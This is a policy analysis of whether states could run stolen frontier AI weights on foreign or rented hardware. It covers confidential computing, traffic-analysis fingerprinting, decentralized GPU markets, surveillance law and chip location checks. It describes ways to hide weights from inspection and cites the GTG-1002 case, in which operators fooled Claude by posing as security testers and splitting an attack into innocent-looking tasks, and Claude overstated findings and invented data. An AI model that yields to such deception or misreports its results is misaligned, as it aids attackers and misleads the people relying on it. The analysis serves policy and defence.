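The H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), which found that the loss shrank as the chips handled more requests at once and longer inputs. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specializes in confidential computing, so both have a reason to make the loss look small. But they also published the bad result in the third row, which arose because the standard software made the accelerator wait for a small encrypted transfer at every step. A patch removed nearly all of that loss.

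A thief who rents one B300 server for $63,000 a month and loses 7.5% of its throughput wastes about $4,700 of that rent. Running a thousand agents takes 608 chips at the upper estimate, and making up for the same loss would take about 50 more. With unpatched software and a 39% loss, it would take nearly 400 more, so a thief has good reason to patch the software.

Encryption also makes the model slower to load. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. If eight chips each received 250 gigabytes at those speeds, loading would take a little over a minute instead of about five seconds, which hardly matters for a server that then runs for months.

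A bigger limitation is that the protection works best within one server. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight accelerators together, but protected mode blocks the usual fast, direct connection between accelerators in different servers. Data has to pass through both servers' main processors instead. An 8-bit copy of the assumed model avoids this problem on B300s because it fits on one server. On H100s it needs four servers, and hiding it there would probably make it much slower. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, loosens this limit by extending the encryption across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat.

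Researchers with physical access to a server have broken protections of this kind, and Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these products to withstand such attacks. The way cloud companies offer the feature can also weaken it. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) examined the leading providers and found that they keep some influence over attestation, even though customers aren't supposed to have to trust them. An ordinary neocloud with no special interest in a customer is unlikely to exploit either weakness, but a state hiding stolen weights might worry about who else has access to the building.

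### What the owner still sees

The machine's owner still knows who signed the contract, which chips the customer uses and when, how much power those chips draw, and how much data goes in and out. The owner also controls the machine, so it can cut off the customer even though it cannot read the model.

Confidential computing doesn't noticeably change the power signal. Asad and Grunseid found that protected chips drew the same power as unprotected ones or slightly less, because they spent more time waiting. The owner could therefore probably still use a probe on the power cables to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari's method would be harder to use, because its readings come from the accelerator's driver, which runs inside the customer's protected machine. With either method, the owner would learn only that the customer runs inference.

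Network traffic may reveal more, because chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and models differ in how fast they produce text and how long their answers are. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets (the small blocks of data that networks carry). Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). Their program identified the right model 97.7% of the time from packet sizes, directions and timing alone, compared with 10% for random guessing.

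A server owner can record the same traffic but would struggle to identify a stolen model this way. The program was trained on many examples from each of the ten models and only had to choose among them. Given traffic from an eleventh, it would have named one of the ten. The developer could supply examples of its own model's traffic, but the thief's hardware and software would change the timing. The researchers also assumed that a listener could separate one conversation from the next, which is difficult when a server sends hundreds of replies at once.

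The owner might learn more about the customer's purpose from traffic. The same program sorted prompts into six categories, such as mathematics and writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. For teams of cooperating agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7% of the time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested 28 commercial models and showed that an eavesdropper can infer whether a user is asking about a chosen topic, such as the legality of money laundering. An owner could perhaps use these methods to learn that a customer's agents spend all day on software bugs. That would only be a reason to ask questions, because many honest security companies use agents the same way.

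Heim and colleagues found that a provider can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which confidential computing prevents.

### Protection for developers and thieves

Developers want confidential computing because it makes weights harder to steal. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 study strongly recommends it for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. RAND's conditions are that the hardware must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must originate and stay inside the protected area, and auditors must have approved the code that handles the weights. A developer that meets these conditions can keep the weights from its own engineers as well as from its cloud provider.

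The feature also lets developers use machines they don't fully trust. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it to builders of frontier models as a way to protect their work on neoclouds around the world. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that staff who run the host computer, storage, network or data center shouldn't be able to read what the customer is protecting. The same should be true when the customer is a thief, because nothing in the process checks who owns the weights, and the accelerator decrypts them for whoever has the key.

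Governments could discourage confidential computing or ask chipmakers to remove it, but that would probably help thieves more than it hurt them. Developers would lose one of their best defenses, and the thief would move to an ordinary server, where the provider could examine the model but very likely wouldn't. Confidential computing matters most to a thief that expects an inspection, whether by the host country's police or by a provider that has just received a list of fingerprints.

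### Checking the customers who use it

A milder policy would require stronger identification from customers who use confidential computing. A provider that rents out virtual machines has to enable the feature for each customer, so it knows who uses it and could ask for proof of ownership and a named contact before enabling it. Hospitals and banks with sensitive records would have little trouble supplying these.

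The main difficulty is how many lawful customers the rule would cover. VentureBeat reports that in a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, 18% of organizations said they already used the technology in production and 57% said they were testing it. The Consortium is an industry group that promotes the technology, so the true figures may be lower. If a provider had 100,000 customers and 18% used it, the rule would add 18,000 identity checks. Demand will probably grow. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Meta and Google already process some users' AI requests this way and predicts that it will become the default.

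A government could narrow the rule to customers who use the feature on eight or more recent accelerators and load their own model. That would exclude most hospitals and banks, which need far less hardware or use a model that someone else supplies. It would still cover a thief running a single copy of the assumed model on B300s. But a thief with a convincing front company would pass the identity check, and any other thief could avoid it by renting an ordinary server. The rule would therefore achieve little unless providers also checked ordinary servers for stolen models.

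Confidential computing doesn't hide how much data a customer loads, so after a theft, investigators could still search providers' records for customers who had loaded a file the size of the stolen model. To inspect the weights, they would have to ask each customer to cooperate, because even under a warrant the provider could hand over only encrypted data.

An honest customer might be able to clear itself without revealing its model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that confidential computing could let customers prove particular facts about their work to a provider or regulator. In this case, the customer would run an agreed fingerprint test inside the protected machine and release only the result, with attestation that the right program had run on the right weights. Engineers would first have to build a test that works on very large models.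 Some innocent companies would refuse to give an outsider's program access to their most valuable secrets, so refusal alone would be weak evidence of theft.

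## Could decentralized GPU marketplaces host a stolen model?

A decentralized marketplace could probably host a few copies of a stolen model, but not a large deployment. These marketplaces rent out accelerators from many independent owners, from data centers with spare servers to people with a gaming computer at home. Renters need less identification than they would at a large cloud company, which would appeal to a thief. But most of the machines are too small for a frontier model, and a model split across many of them runs very slowly.

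### From listing to payment

Akash is one of the most decentralized of these markets. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The customer describes the machine it wants, the software to run and the highest price it will pay. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains that this request opens an order, on which providers can bid for about five minutes. When the customer accepts a bid, a lease fixes the price and reserves the hardware.

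The customer pays from a deposit made in a credit pegged to the dollar, according to Akash's *Core Concepts*. In some circumstances it can add the network's own cryptocurrency, AKT. The provider draws its earnings from the deposit over time, and the customer gets back whatever is left. Either party can end the lease, according to Akash's *Providers & Leases*.

Akash records the order, the bids and the lease on a public ledger, while the details of the customer's software go straight to the provider. Anyone can see that some account rented a machine of a certain size on a certain day, but not who controls the account or what it runs. After a theft, investigators could search these records freely, whereas they would need a cloud company's cooperation or a court order to search its rental records.

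Vast.ai works more like a booking site. An owner installs the company's program, sets a price and lists the machine, and a renter picks it from the site. The company collects the renter's payment and pays the owner.

### Whom the markets check

Most of the identity checks these markets describe are for hardware owners. Owners must verify their identity before listing a machine on Vast.ai, according to the company's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. Vast.ai also documents who owns the data centers in its more secure tier and where their money comes from (*Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*). Aethir, a network that pays owners in cryptocurrency, lets them connect hardware with only a crypto wallet, but they must complete an identity check before withdrawing earnings (*Connect Wallet and KYC*).

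These checks protect renters from dishonest owners, but they don't help owners learn about renters. io.net advertises "No approvals, contracts, or wait lists" to renters in *The Intelligent Stack*. On Akash, a renter needs a funded account but not approval from a central company.

### How much of the hardware is big enough?

The markets' own figures are a poor guide to supply. io.net advertises more than 30,000 verified GPUs in over 130 countries, but a count of 327,000 has also circulated for the same network. Neither count separates data center chips from gaming cards. io.net's price claims are also inconsistent. It promises savings of up to 70%, but its example, an H100 at $2.19 an hour instead of $12.29 at Amazon, is a saving of 82%.

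Data center chips were scarce on these markets in 2024. According to a press release carried by CryptoRank (2024), 1,000 H100s from io.net and Aethir would triple the number available from competing crypto networks. That would mean those competitors had between 330 and 500 H100s in total, depending on how you read "triple".

The best evidence of real supply comes from a project in mid-2025, when the American company Prime Intellect invited GPU owners around the world to help generate training data. The company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs took part over three days. These included 736 data center chips, in 49 servers of eight H200s and 43 servers of eight H100s, and many of the rest were gaming cards. This count also comes from the company itself, but the machines produced four million answers that its software checked. It doesn't show how many GPUs owners would rent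 to a stranger, and supply may have grown since.

An H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a 4-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier. An H100 server is too small. So the pool could have held at most 49 copies without splitting any between servers, and each would have had little working memory left.

A pool like this could easily serve a team of analysts but would struggle to run a thousand agents. Artificial Analysis measured 1.4 agents per H200, so the pool's 392 H200s would support about 550 agents, and probably fewer with a model as large as the one assumed here. The pool could not support a national public service. However, some of the B300s that lost their Chinese tenants in November 2026 may end up on these markets, and a single server with eight of them would hold a full 8-bit copy of the model.

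Price is a weak reason to use these markets, because an intelligence service would hardly care about the savings. At io.net's advertised rate, the 32 H100s needed for an 8-bit copy would cost about $51,000 a month, compared with $64,000 at the October market price.

### Keeping each copy in one server

The simplest way to use a marketplace is to put a whole copy of the model on each rented server, so that only questions and answers cross the internet. The program Mesh LLM, which McKelvey (2026) presented in *Mesh LLM* as a way to pool machines in different places, does this whenever it can. According to the project's own page, *mesh llm*, distance then delays the first word of an answer but does not slow the words that follow.

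A server can generate text very quickly when it doesn't have to wait for the internet. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that eight B200s serving one user have enough memory bandwidth to generate at most about 3,000 tokens a second with GLM-5, a large Chinese open model. Real systems are much slower but still fast, such as Kimi K3 at 370 tokens a second.

### Why splitting a model over the internet is slow

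An operator without a big enough server can divide the model's layers among several machines. The first machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next, and so on until the last machine produces a token. That token has to return to the first machine before work on the next one can start, because each token depends on the ones before it. The time for one token is therefore a sum over all the machines:

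*time per token = total computing time + total delay between machines*

Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) describes two machines 100 milliseconds apart. Each token spends 200 milliseconds in transit, so the pair can generate at most five tokens a second for one user, even with infinitely fast chips.

The table applies the same calculation to the assumed model, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between machines. It excludes computing time and counts only the memory needed for the weights. The answer is 444 tokens long, the median used earlier.

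| Layout | Machines | Delay per token | Time to write 444 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copy in one server, at 30 tokens a second | 1 | none | 15 seconds |
| 8-bit copy over four H100 servers | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 4-bit copy over gaming cards with 24 GB each | 42 | 2.1 seconds | 15.5 minutes |

Batching 100 texts together could raise the total output of the four H100 servers to as much as 500 tokens a second, if they had enough working memory. Each user would still get no more than five tokens a second. That might suit an agency that wants to summarize documents overnight, but not hackers who need the model to react to what it finds.

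### Measured speeds

Petals, the best-known early system, ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022). It generated 0.83 tokens a second.

Newer systems are faster, though most tests use much smaller models. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model across California, New Jersey and Canada. Its system, BloomBee, generated 32 texts at once at a total of 108 tokens a second, or about 3.4 per text. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) split a 12-billion-parameter model between a local machine and a cloud server. Each step took 125 milliseconds, 63% of which was spent waiting for the network.

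The most impressive figure comes second-hand from Starlog's *Shard*, which describes a research project that ran a 671-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second on GPUs scattered across the internet. At that speed each token takes 33 milliseconds, less than half the 78-millisecond round trip in the split-inference test. To match it over links that slow, a system would have to produce several tokens per trip.

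| System | Parameters | Where the machines were | Tokens per second for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals (2022) | 176 billion | Europe and North America | 0.8 |
| BloomBee (2026) | 30 billion | California, New Jersey, Canada | 3.4 |
| Split inference (2026) | 12 billion | Two sites, 78 ms round trip | about 8 |
| Shard | 671 billion | Scattered across the internet | 30, as reported |

A helper model that guesses upcoming tokens, like the one engineers added to K3, can produce several tokens from one trip through the machines. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 2.6 times, but its tests used 8-billion-parameter models and links hundreds of times faster than a typical internet connection. Guessing also sends more data, since every proposed token has to travel through all the machines. Chen and colleagues found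 that guessing raised output by 12.5% on data center links but cut it from 95 to 75 tokens a second at 250 megabits per second.

The distance between machines greatly affects how fast a split model runs. In the forum discussion *Mesh LLM*, a developer of the software reported about 10 tokens a second on the large open model GLM 5.2 in a home laboratory with simulated delays of 5 milliseconds. The developer said splitting works well between machines in one metropolitan area but is "not super fast on global WAN" (long-distance links). Capacity can be low even over short distances. In *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), seven gaming cards about 10 milliseconds apart served a 32-billion-parameter model and completed roughly 0.4 requests a second. A thousand agents, each sending a request every half-minute, would need about 33 requests a second.

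Long inputs make splitting even less attractive for agents. In a model as wide as GPT-3, the intermediate results for one token take up 24 kilobytes, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). Processing an agent's history of 142,000 tokens would therefore send about 3.5 gigabytes over every link between machines, some 6,000 times the size of the text. At 300 megabits per second, this would take a minute and a half per link. With caching, this transfer happens only once per session, unless a machine drops out.

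A patient thief might do just as well with a single machine at home. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who ran K3 with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory and two gaming cards. The user compressed the weights to about two bits each, which probably made the model worse. The machine processed input at 50 to 70 tokens a second, so a 142,000-token history would take about 40 minutes. But it answered short questions about as fast as BloomBee.

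### Strangers' machines

Splitting a model has one security advantage for the thief, because an owner with one of 42 gaming cards holds about 2% of the weights and can't run or resell the model. But the thief then depends on 42 strangers instead of one, and gaming cards lack the confidential computing that could hide the weights on a data center chip. An owner whose card holds a few complete layers might be able to match those layers against a developer's fingerprint.

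Each added machine makes the whole system less reliable. If each one is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all 42 are available at once only 66% of the time. The 2023 paper on distributed inference simulated such failures with a small model split into four parts. When one transfer in a thousand failed, a system that restarted from the beginning after each failure slowed from 15.5 tokens a second to 0.48 on texts of 1,024 tokens. A system designed to replace failed machines slowed from 10.7 to 7.8, but it needs spare machines that already hold the same layers.

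Owners can also cheat, for example by running a cheaper model and charging for the expensive one. Prime Intellect's software checks for this using about a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to repeat the work. A thief could use similar checks, though they would not stop an owner from copying the weights.

Decentralized GPU marketplaces are mostly a poor choice for a state. Their main attraction is that they don't check renters' identities, but an intelligence service with a convincing front company can often pass the checks at an ordinary neocloud, which offers better machines and a single, more predictable owner. The marketplaces make more sense for a criminal group that has the weights but no front company and needs to run only one copy of the model.

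### Do export rules reach these networks?

American export rules control the hardware more easily than its rental. An owner in Malaysia needs a license to import an H200 server, whether for listing on Vast.ai or for its own work. Once the server is running, the main restriction on renting it out is section 744.24, which sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers, more than almost any owner on these markets has to rent.

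Counting the owners' machines together might not change the result. The 736 data center chips in Prime Intellect's pool come to about 11.6 million TPP, so a Chinese company could have rented all of them and stayed just under the limit. If the gaming cards also count, they might have pushed the total over the limit.

The machines in a larger pool might count as "linked data centers". Prime Intellect's system groups servers by location, assigns their work and reassigns it when a server fails, which sounds a lot like facilities that share resources and balance workloads. Akash's providers compete for customers and run their sites separately, so the description fits them poorly.

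The rule also depends on what the owner knows. An owner who rents to an anonymous account doesn't know that the customer is Chinese, but BIS could argue that listing hundreds of advanced chips on an anonymous market is a deliberate way to avoid finding out. That argument would be much weaker against an owner with one server who follows the market's standard procedure.

Proposals for screening cloud customers would work better for some of these markets than others. Vast.ai takes payment from renters and connects them to machines, so it looks like an infrastructure provider even though other people own the hardware. A rule like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 could plausibly require it to identify foreign renters. On Akash, that duty would probably fall on each data center, which may know its customer only as an account number. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS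 clearer authority over such rentals, but BIS would still have to find a party it could hold responsible.

Cryptocurrency offers a partial precedent. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hid where money came from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction automatic programs that nobody can own or change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A market for computing power is easier to regulate because its software can't run a model without hardware. Somebody has to buy the accelerators, pay for their electricity and replace them, and most owners with servers big enough for a frontier model are businesses that a government can find.

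## Would a state trust foreign machines with a stolen model?

A state would probably trust foreign machines with a stolen model for hacking, where it already accepts some exposure, but would keep classified analysis at home. Its security service would have to protect both the content of the work, such as which ministries its hackers are attacking, and the theft itself, which could come out even if the work were not sensitive.

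### What a security service would worry about

Someone might find the model and trace it to the thief. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber unit) reported a similar case. QTFY's scanning system sent tasks to a pool of machines, mostly leased servers outside China, and processed more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024. The agencies still named the Nanjing company behind the group, as well as two units of China's Ministry of State Security that did business with the company. They also worked out from browser data that Chinese government staff in places such as Jilin and Sichuan had used the group's relay network.

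The host could also copy the weights, for itself or for its government, although confidential computing would make that much harder. The damage depends on who gets the copy. The US government could presumably obtain the original from its developer, so it would want the thief's copy mainly as evidence and to see what the thief had changed. Any other government would get a leading American model for nothing. No public case involves AI weights, but intelligence services copy other valuable technical files. In March 2014, Der Spiegel reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network and obtained source code for some of the company's products. Huawei's network was in China, so keeping a model at home doesn't entirely remove this danger.

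Prompts may reveal more than the weights do. Anyone who read an agent's history would learn what the state is looking for and what it has already found. The best example is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

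Anthropic could see whom the group was attacking, confirm that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded and tell where human operators stepped in. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic also found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams. A company that rents out bare machines normally sees far less, but it could learn as much by reading the server's memory.

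Another intelligence service that controlled the machine could alter the weights, the surrounding software or the text going in and out, so that the model gave wrong answers on important subjects. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a program most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

Sabotage of a model might be even harder to notice, because models make mistakes anyway. Claude often overstated its findings to GTG-1002 and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, which would make sabotage easier to notice.

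A thief with a second copy at home could put the same questions to both and compare the answers. If a saboteur alters answers at random, and the two copies otherwise agree, the calculation is:

*chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − share of answers altered)^(number of answers checked)*

Checking 300 random answers gives a 95% chance of catching a saboteur who alters one answer in 100, but only a 3% chance if the saboteur alters one in 10,000. A careful saboteur would change only the answers about, say, one weapons program, and a random check would probably miss them.

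Finally, the host could cut off access. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over ten days as it found them. Even an intelligence service from a friendly country can lose services from a foreign provider. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's European data centers, and Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services the following month. A state using a front company would have almost no one to complain to. It would also be most likely to lose access during a crisis, when Washington would press host governments hardest and the state would most need the model.

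### How far American law reaches

An American cloud company would be a particularly bad choice of host. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US court can issue a warrant for customers' data held by a technology company if there is probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. Microsoft disputed whether such a warrant covered data stored abroad, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a company must now produce any data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them. The text quoted by Bitkower and Orpett covers records about the customer as well as the contents of files.

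If Amazon rented machines in Malaysia to a front company, an American judge could order Amazon to hand over the billing records and probably the stored weights. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, so prosecutors with good evidence against the customer should be able to get a warrant. A Malaysian operator with no business in the United States would be much harder to reach, and investigators would normally have to ask Malaysia for help.

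Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The agencies don't need to suspect a crime or get a separate court order for each target. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government says this collection contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

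In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies the law covers, after the surveillance court ruled that one kind of provider fell outside it. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, objected to the change and considers the new wording extremely broad. It cites a New York Times report that the provider was a data center for cloud computing. The Senate Intelligence Committee replied in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that the government intended to use the change against an "extremely small" number of companies. Even on the committee's narrow reading, the law seems to cover the kind of company a thief would rent from.

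Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The surveillance court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and orders issued before the expiry stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Those orders last until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. A company that disobeys a court order to comply still risks contempt. In late November, Congress was still debating whether to renew the law before the new members arrived, and whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a foreign government.

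If Congress lets section 702 expire, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could probably meet that test for a front company they had already investigated. But they could no longer use section 702 to watch large numbers of foreigners on weaker grounds, which is how they might have found the company.

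Choosing a non-American operator would avoid most of these legal demands, but American agencies can also hack machines abroad without any company's help. A thief might fear hacking more than a warrant. A criminal case eventually becomes public, and the thief then knows to stop, but an intelligence agency that found the model could leave it running and read the prompts for months.

### What China tells its own officials

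China's Ministry of State Security has repeatedly warned about storing data on other people's machines. Dang reported in *China’s top spy agency warns officials to avoid storing classified data* that the ministry told officials not to keep classified information in cloud services because foreign spies were after it. Nguyễn reported in *China warns of national security risks from data storage services* that in March 2026 the ministry warned businesses that paying third parties to store data could endanger national security. The March warning followed a cyberattack from abroad on a Chinese shopping platform's database.

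In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security's notice *AI Transfer Stations* warned about services that resell access to Chinese and foreign AI models. According to the South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), some operators stored users' data without adequate encryption or secretly replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one, and some platforms contained backdoors. The ministry was worried about ordinary developers, but a foreign host could leak or tamper with a stolen model's work in much the same ways. The FBI, conversely, is concerned about foreign apps that store users' prompts on servers in China.

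Chinese law is strict about sending secrets abroad. Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that is vital to national security and interests, that officials have formally designated, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Officials could easily designate a stolen American model as a state secret, along with most of the questions a weapons analyst would ask it. Article 28 forbids sending media that contain state secrets out of the mainland, according to *Classified information in China*. The law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. Those companies would include a cloud company that helped run the model.

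These rules should stop an analyst from renting a server in Bangkok on his own. They would do little to stop an operation that China's leaders wanted, because the people who approved it could also approve an exception. The rules and warnings are therefore better evidence of what the security service fears than of what the leadership would do.

### Do the risks deter anyone?

State-linked hackers have worked from rented foreign machines for years despite these risks. The earliest QTFY attack that the American agencies list was in May 2018. Targets emailed complaints to one of the group's accounts in 2019 and 2020, including one that read "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." The group was still scanning an American election system in June 2026.

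Salt Typhoon, a better-known set of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, has also used rented virtual servers, along with hacked routers. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies, from 13 countries in all, described its methods in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). They also named three Chinese companies involved, but QTFY kept operating after the report came out.

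Public exposure may also come too late to matter. More than eight years passed between QTFY's first listed attack and the public advisory, and a stolen model would be obsolete much sooner than that. American agencies probably knew about the group long before the advisory, though.

GTG-1002 took a bigger risk by using Claude on Anthropic's own service. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. The deception worked long enough to launch the campaign, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators must have realized that an American company could read their requests. If they had run a stolen model on a rented server, Anthropic could not have read their prompts or closed their accounts. Hackers who were willing to use Anthropic's service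 would probably be willing to use a rented server for similar work.

The comparison is limited because GTG-1002 and QTFY risked little that they couldn't replace. A group can register a new account or lease another scanning server, but if investigators found stolen weights, the thief's government could face sanctions, and the developer would look for the security hole that let the thief in. The public record is also biased, since it contains only detected operations. It doesn't show how many intelligence services considered foreign machines and decided against them, or how many used them undetected.

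Accusations alone have done little to deter companies in the most similar AI cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation by April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American agencies were still warning about those companies in September.

### Which work might go abroad

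A harmless public chatbot could reveal the theft to millions of people, so the use with the least sensitive prompts is not necessarily the safest. There is no confirmed case of a state running stolen weights, so the ratings in this table are judgments based on the cases above.

| Use of the stolen model | Sensitivity of the prompts | Chance of revealing the theft | Would a state host it abroad? |
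|---|---|---|---|
| Classified analysis | Very high | Fairly low, with few users | Unlikely |
| Deniable cyber operations | High | Moderate | Plausible |
| Industrial research | Moderate | Moderate, rising with each company involved | Possible |
| Commercial service | Mostly low | Very high | Very unlikely |

Classified analysis needs only one or two copies of the model, which nearly any state could run at home. China's laws and warnings are direct evidence that its security service wants such work kept inside the country. It is an inference that China's leadership would apply the same policy to a stolen model, and Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud shows that a capable intelligence service sometimes chooses foreign machines. A government with hardly any suitable chips might have to choose between foreign machines and not using the model at all.

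There is good evidence that state hackers use rented servers and tolerate a foreign company seeing their work. It is an inference that they would also put stolen weights on such servers, and there is a strong argument against it. Hackers can keep the model at home and still make an attack appear to come from abroad by having the model act through ordinary rented servers, which are cheap and hold no weights. Deniability is therefore a weak reason to move the model. A shortage of chips is a better reason, particularly for a state that wants to run hundreds of agents at once.

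Industrial research might include designing chips or searching for new drugs. Chinese companies already train their own models in foreign data centers, so they evidently trust foreign operators with some commercial secrets. It is unclear whether their government would let them use a stolen model there. Each company that took part would add engineers who might reveal the theft, and many of these companies could do much of the same work with a lawful open model.

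A commercial service built directly on the stolen weights would be reckless, since the developer could sign up as a customer and test whether the model was its own. Hosting a distilled copy abroad under a company's own name would look like ordinary business, but nobody has shown that a state has made such a copy from stolen weights.

### Freeing chips at home

A state with a reasonable supply of chips could keep the stolen model at home and send harmless work abroad. Suppose a Chinese company moves a public chatbot from domestic machines to 6,000 rented B300s in Southeast Asia. At the earlier rate of 1.65 agents per chip, the computing power freed at home could run about 9,900 agents on the stolen model. Slower domestic chips would change this estimate little, because the chatbot would have occupied more of them.

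The real gain would be smaller if the company would have rented abroad anyway or never offered the chatbot:

*domestic capacity freed = capacity rented abroad × share of its work that would otherwise run at home*

If the share is a quarter, the move frees the equivalent of 1,500 B300s, enough for about 2,500 agents.

The first half of this argument is well supported, since China has been short of chips and Tencent reportedly arranged to use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. The rest is an inference, because no public evidence shows Beijing giving the freed capacity to an intelligence service. Tencent would surely prefer to use spare chips for its own customers, so the government would have to pay for them or take them. The argument also matters little for a team of analysts, because the team needs few chips.

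If a state runs a thousand agents or more, though, renting foreign machines could help it use a stolen model that never leaves the country. Inspectors examining the rented machines would find a lawful chatbot answering ordinary questions, and a fingerprint test would find no stolen weights. Section 744.24 could still reduce the benefit by restricting leases of that size.

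## Could chips be made to refuse unlicensed models?

Engineers could probably build an accelerator that refuses to run a model without a digital license, but nobody had publicly done so by December 2026. Some proposals for on-chip controls would make a chip report its location, others would make it report what it is running, and a few would let it run only what an authority has approved. Congress is considering location checks, which would not stop someone from running a stolen model on a lawfully rented machine.

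### A chip that reports where it is

A location check relies on the private key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2*

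A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes indirect routes, so engineers can assume a lower speed to get a tighter estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that, under that assumption, an owner with a fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. A slow reply proves little, though a regulator could treat it as a reason to inspect.

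The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also reports that a rough prototype already works on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version, starting with Blackwell chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.

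Location checks are meant to catch smuggled chips. A rented chip in Malaysia is still where its seller shipped it, so it would pass the checks even while running a stolen model for a customer in another country. If the checks made smuggling harder, renting would become more attractive.

### The Chip Security Act

The bipartisan Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In June its House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Congress was still negotiating over the proposal in mid-November and expected to release the defense bill's final text in December.

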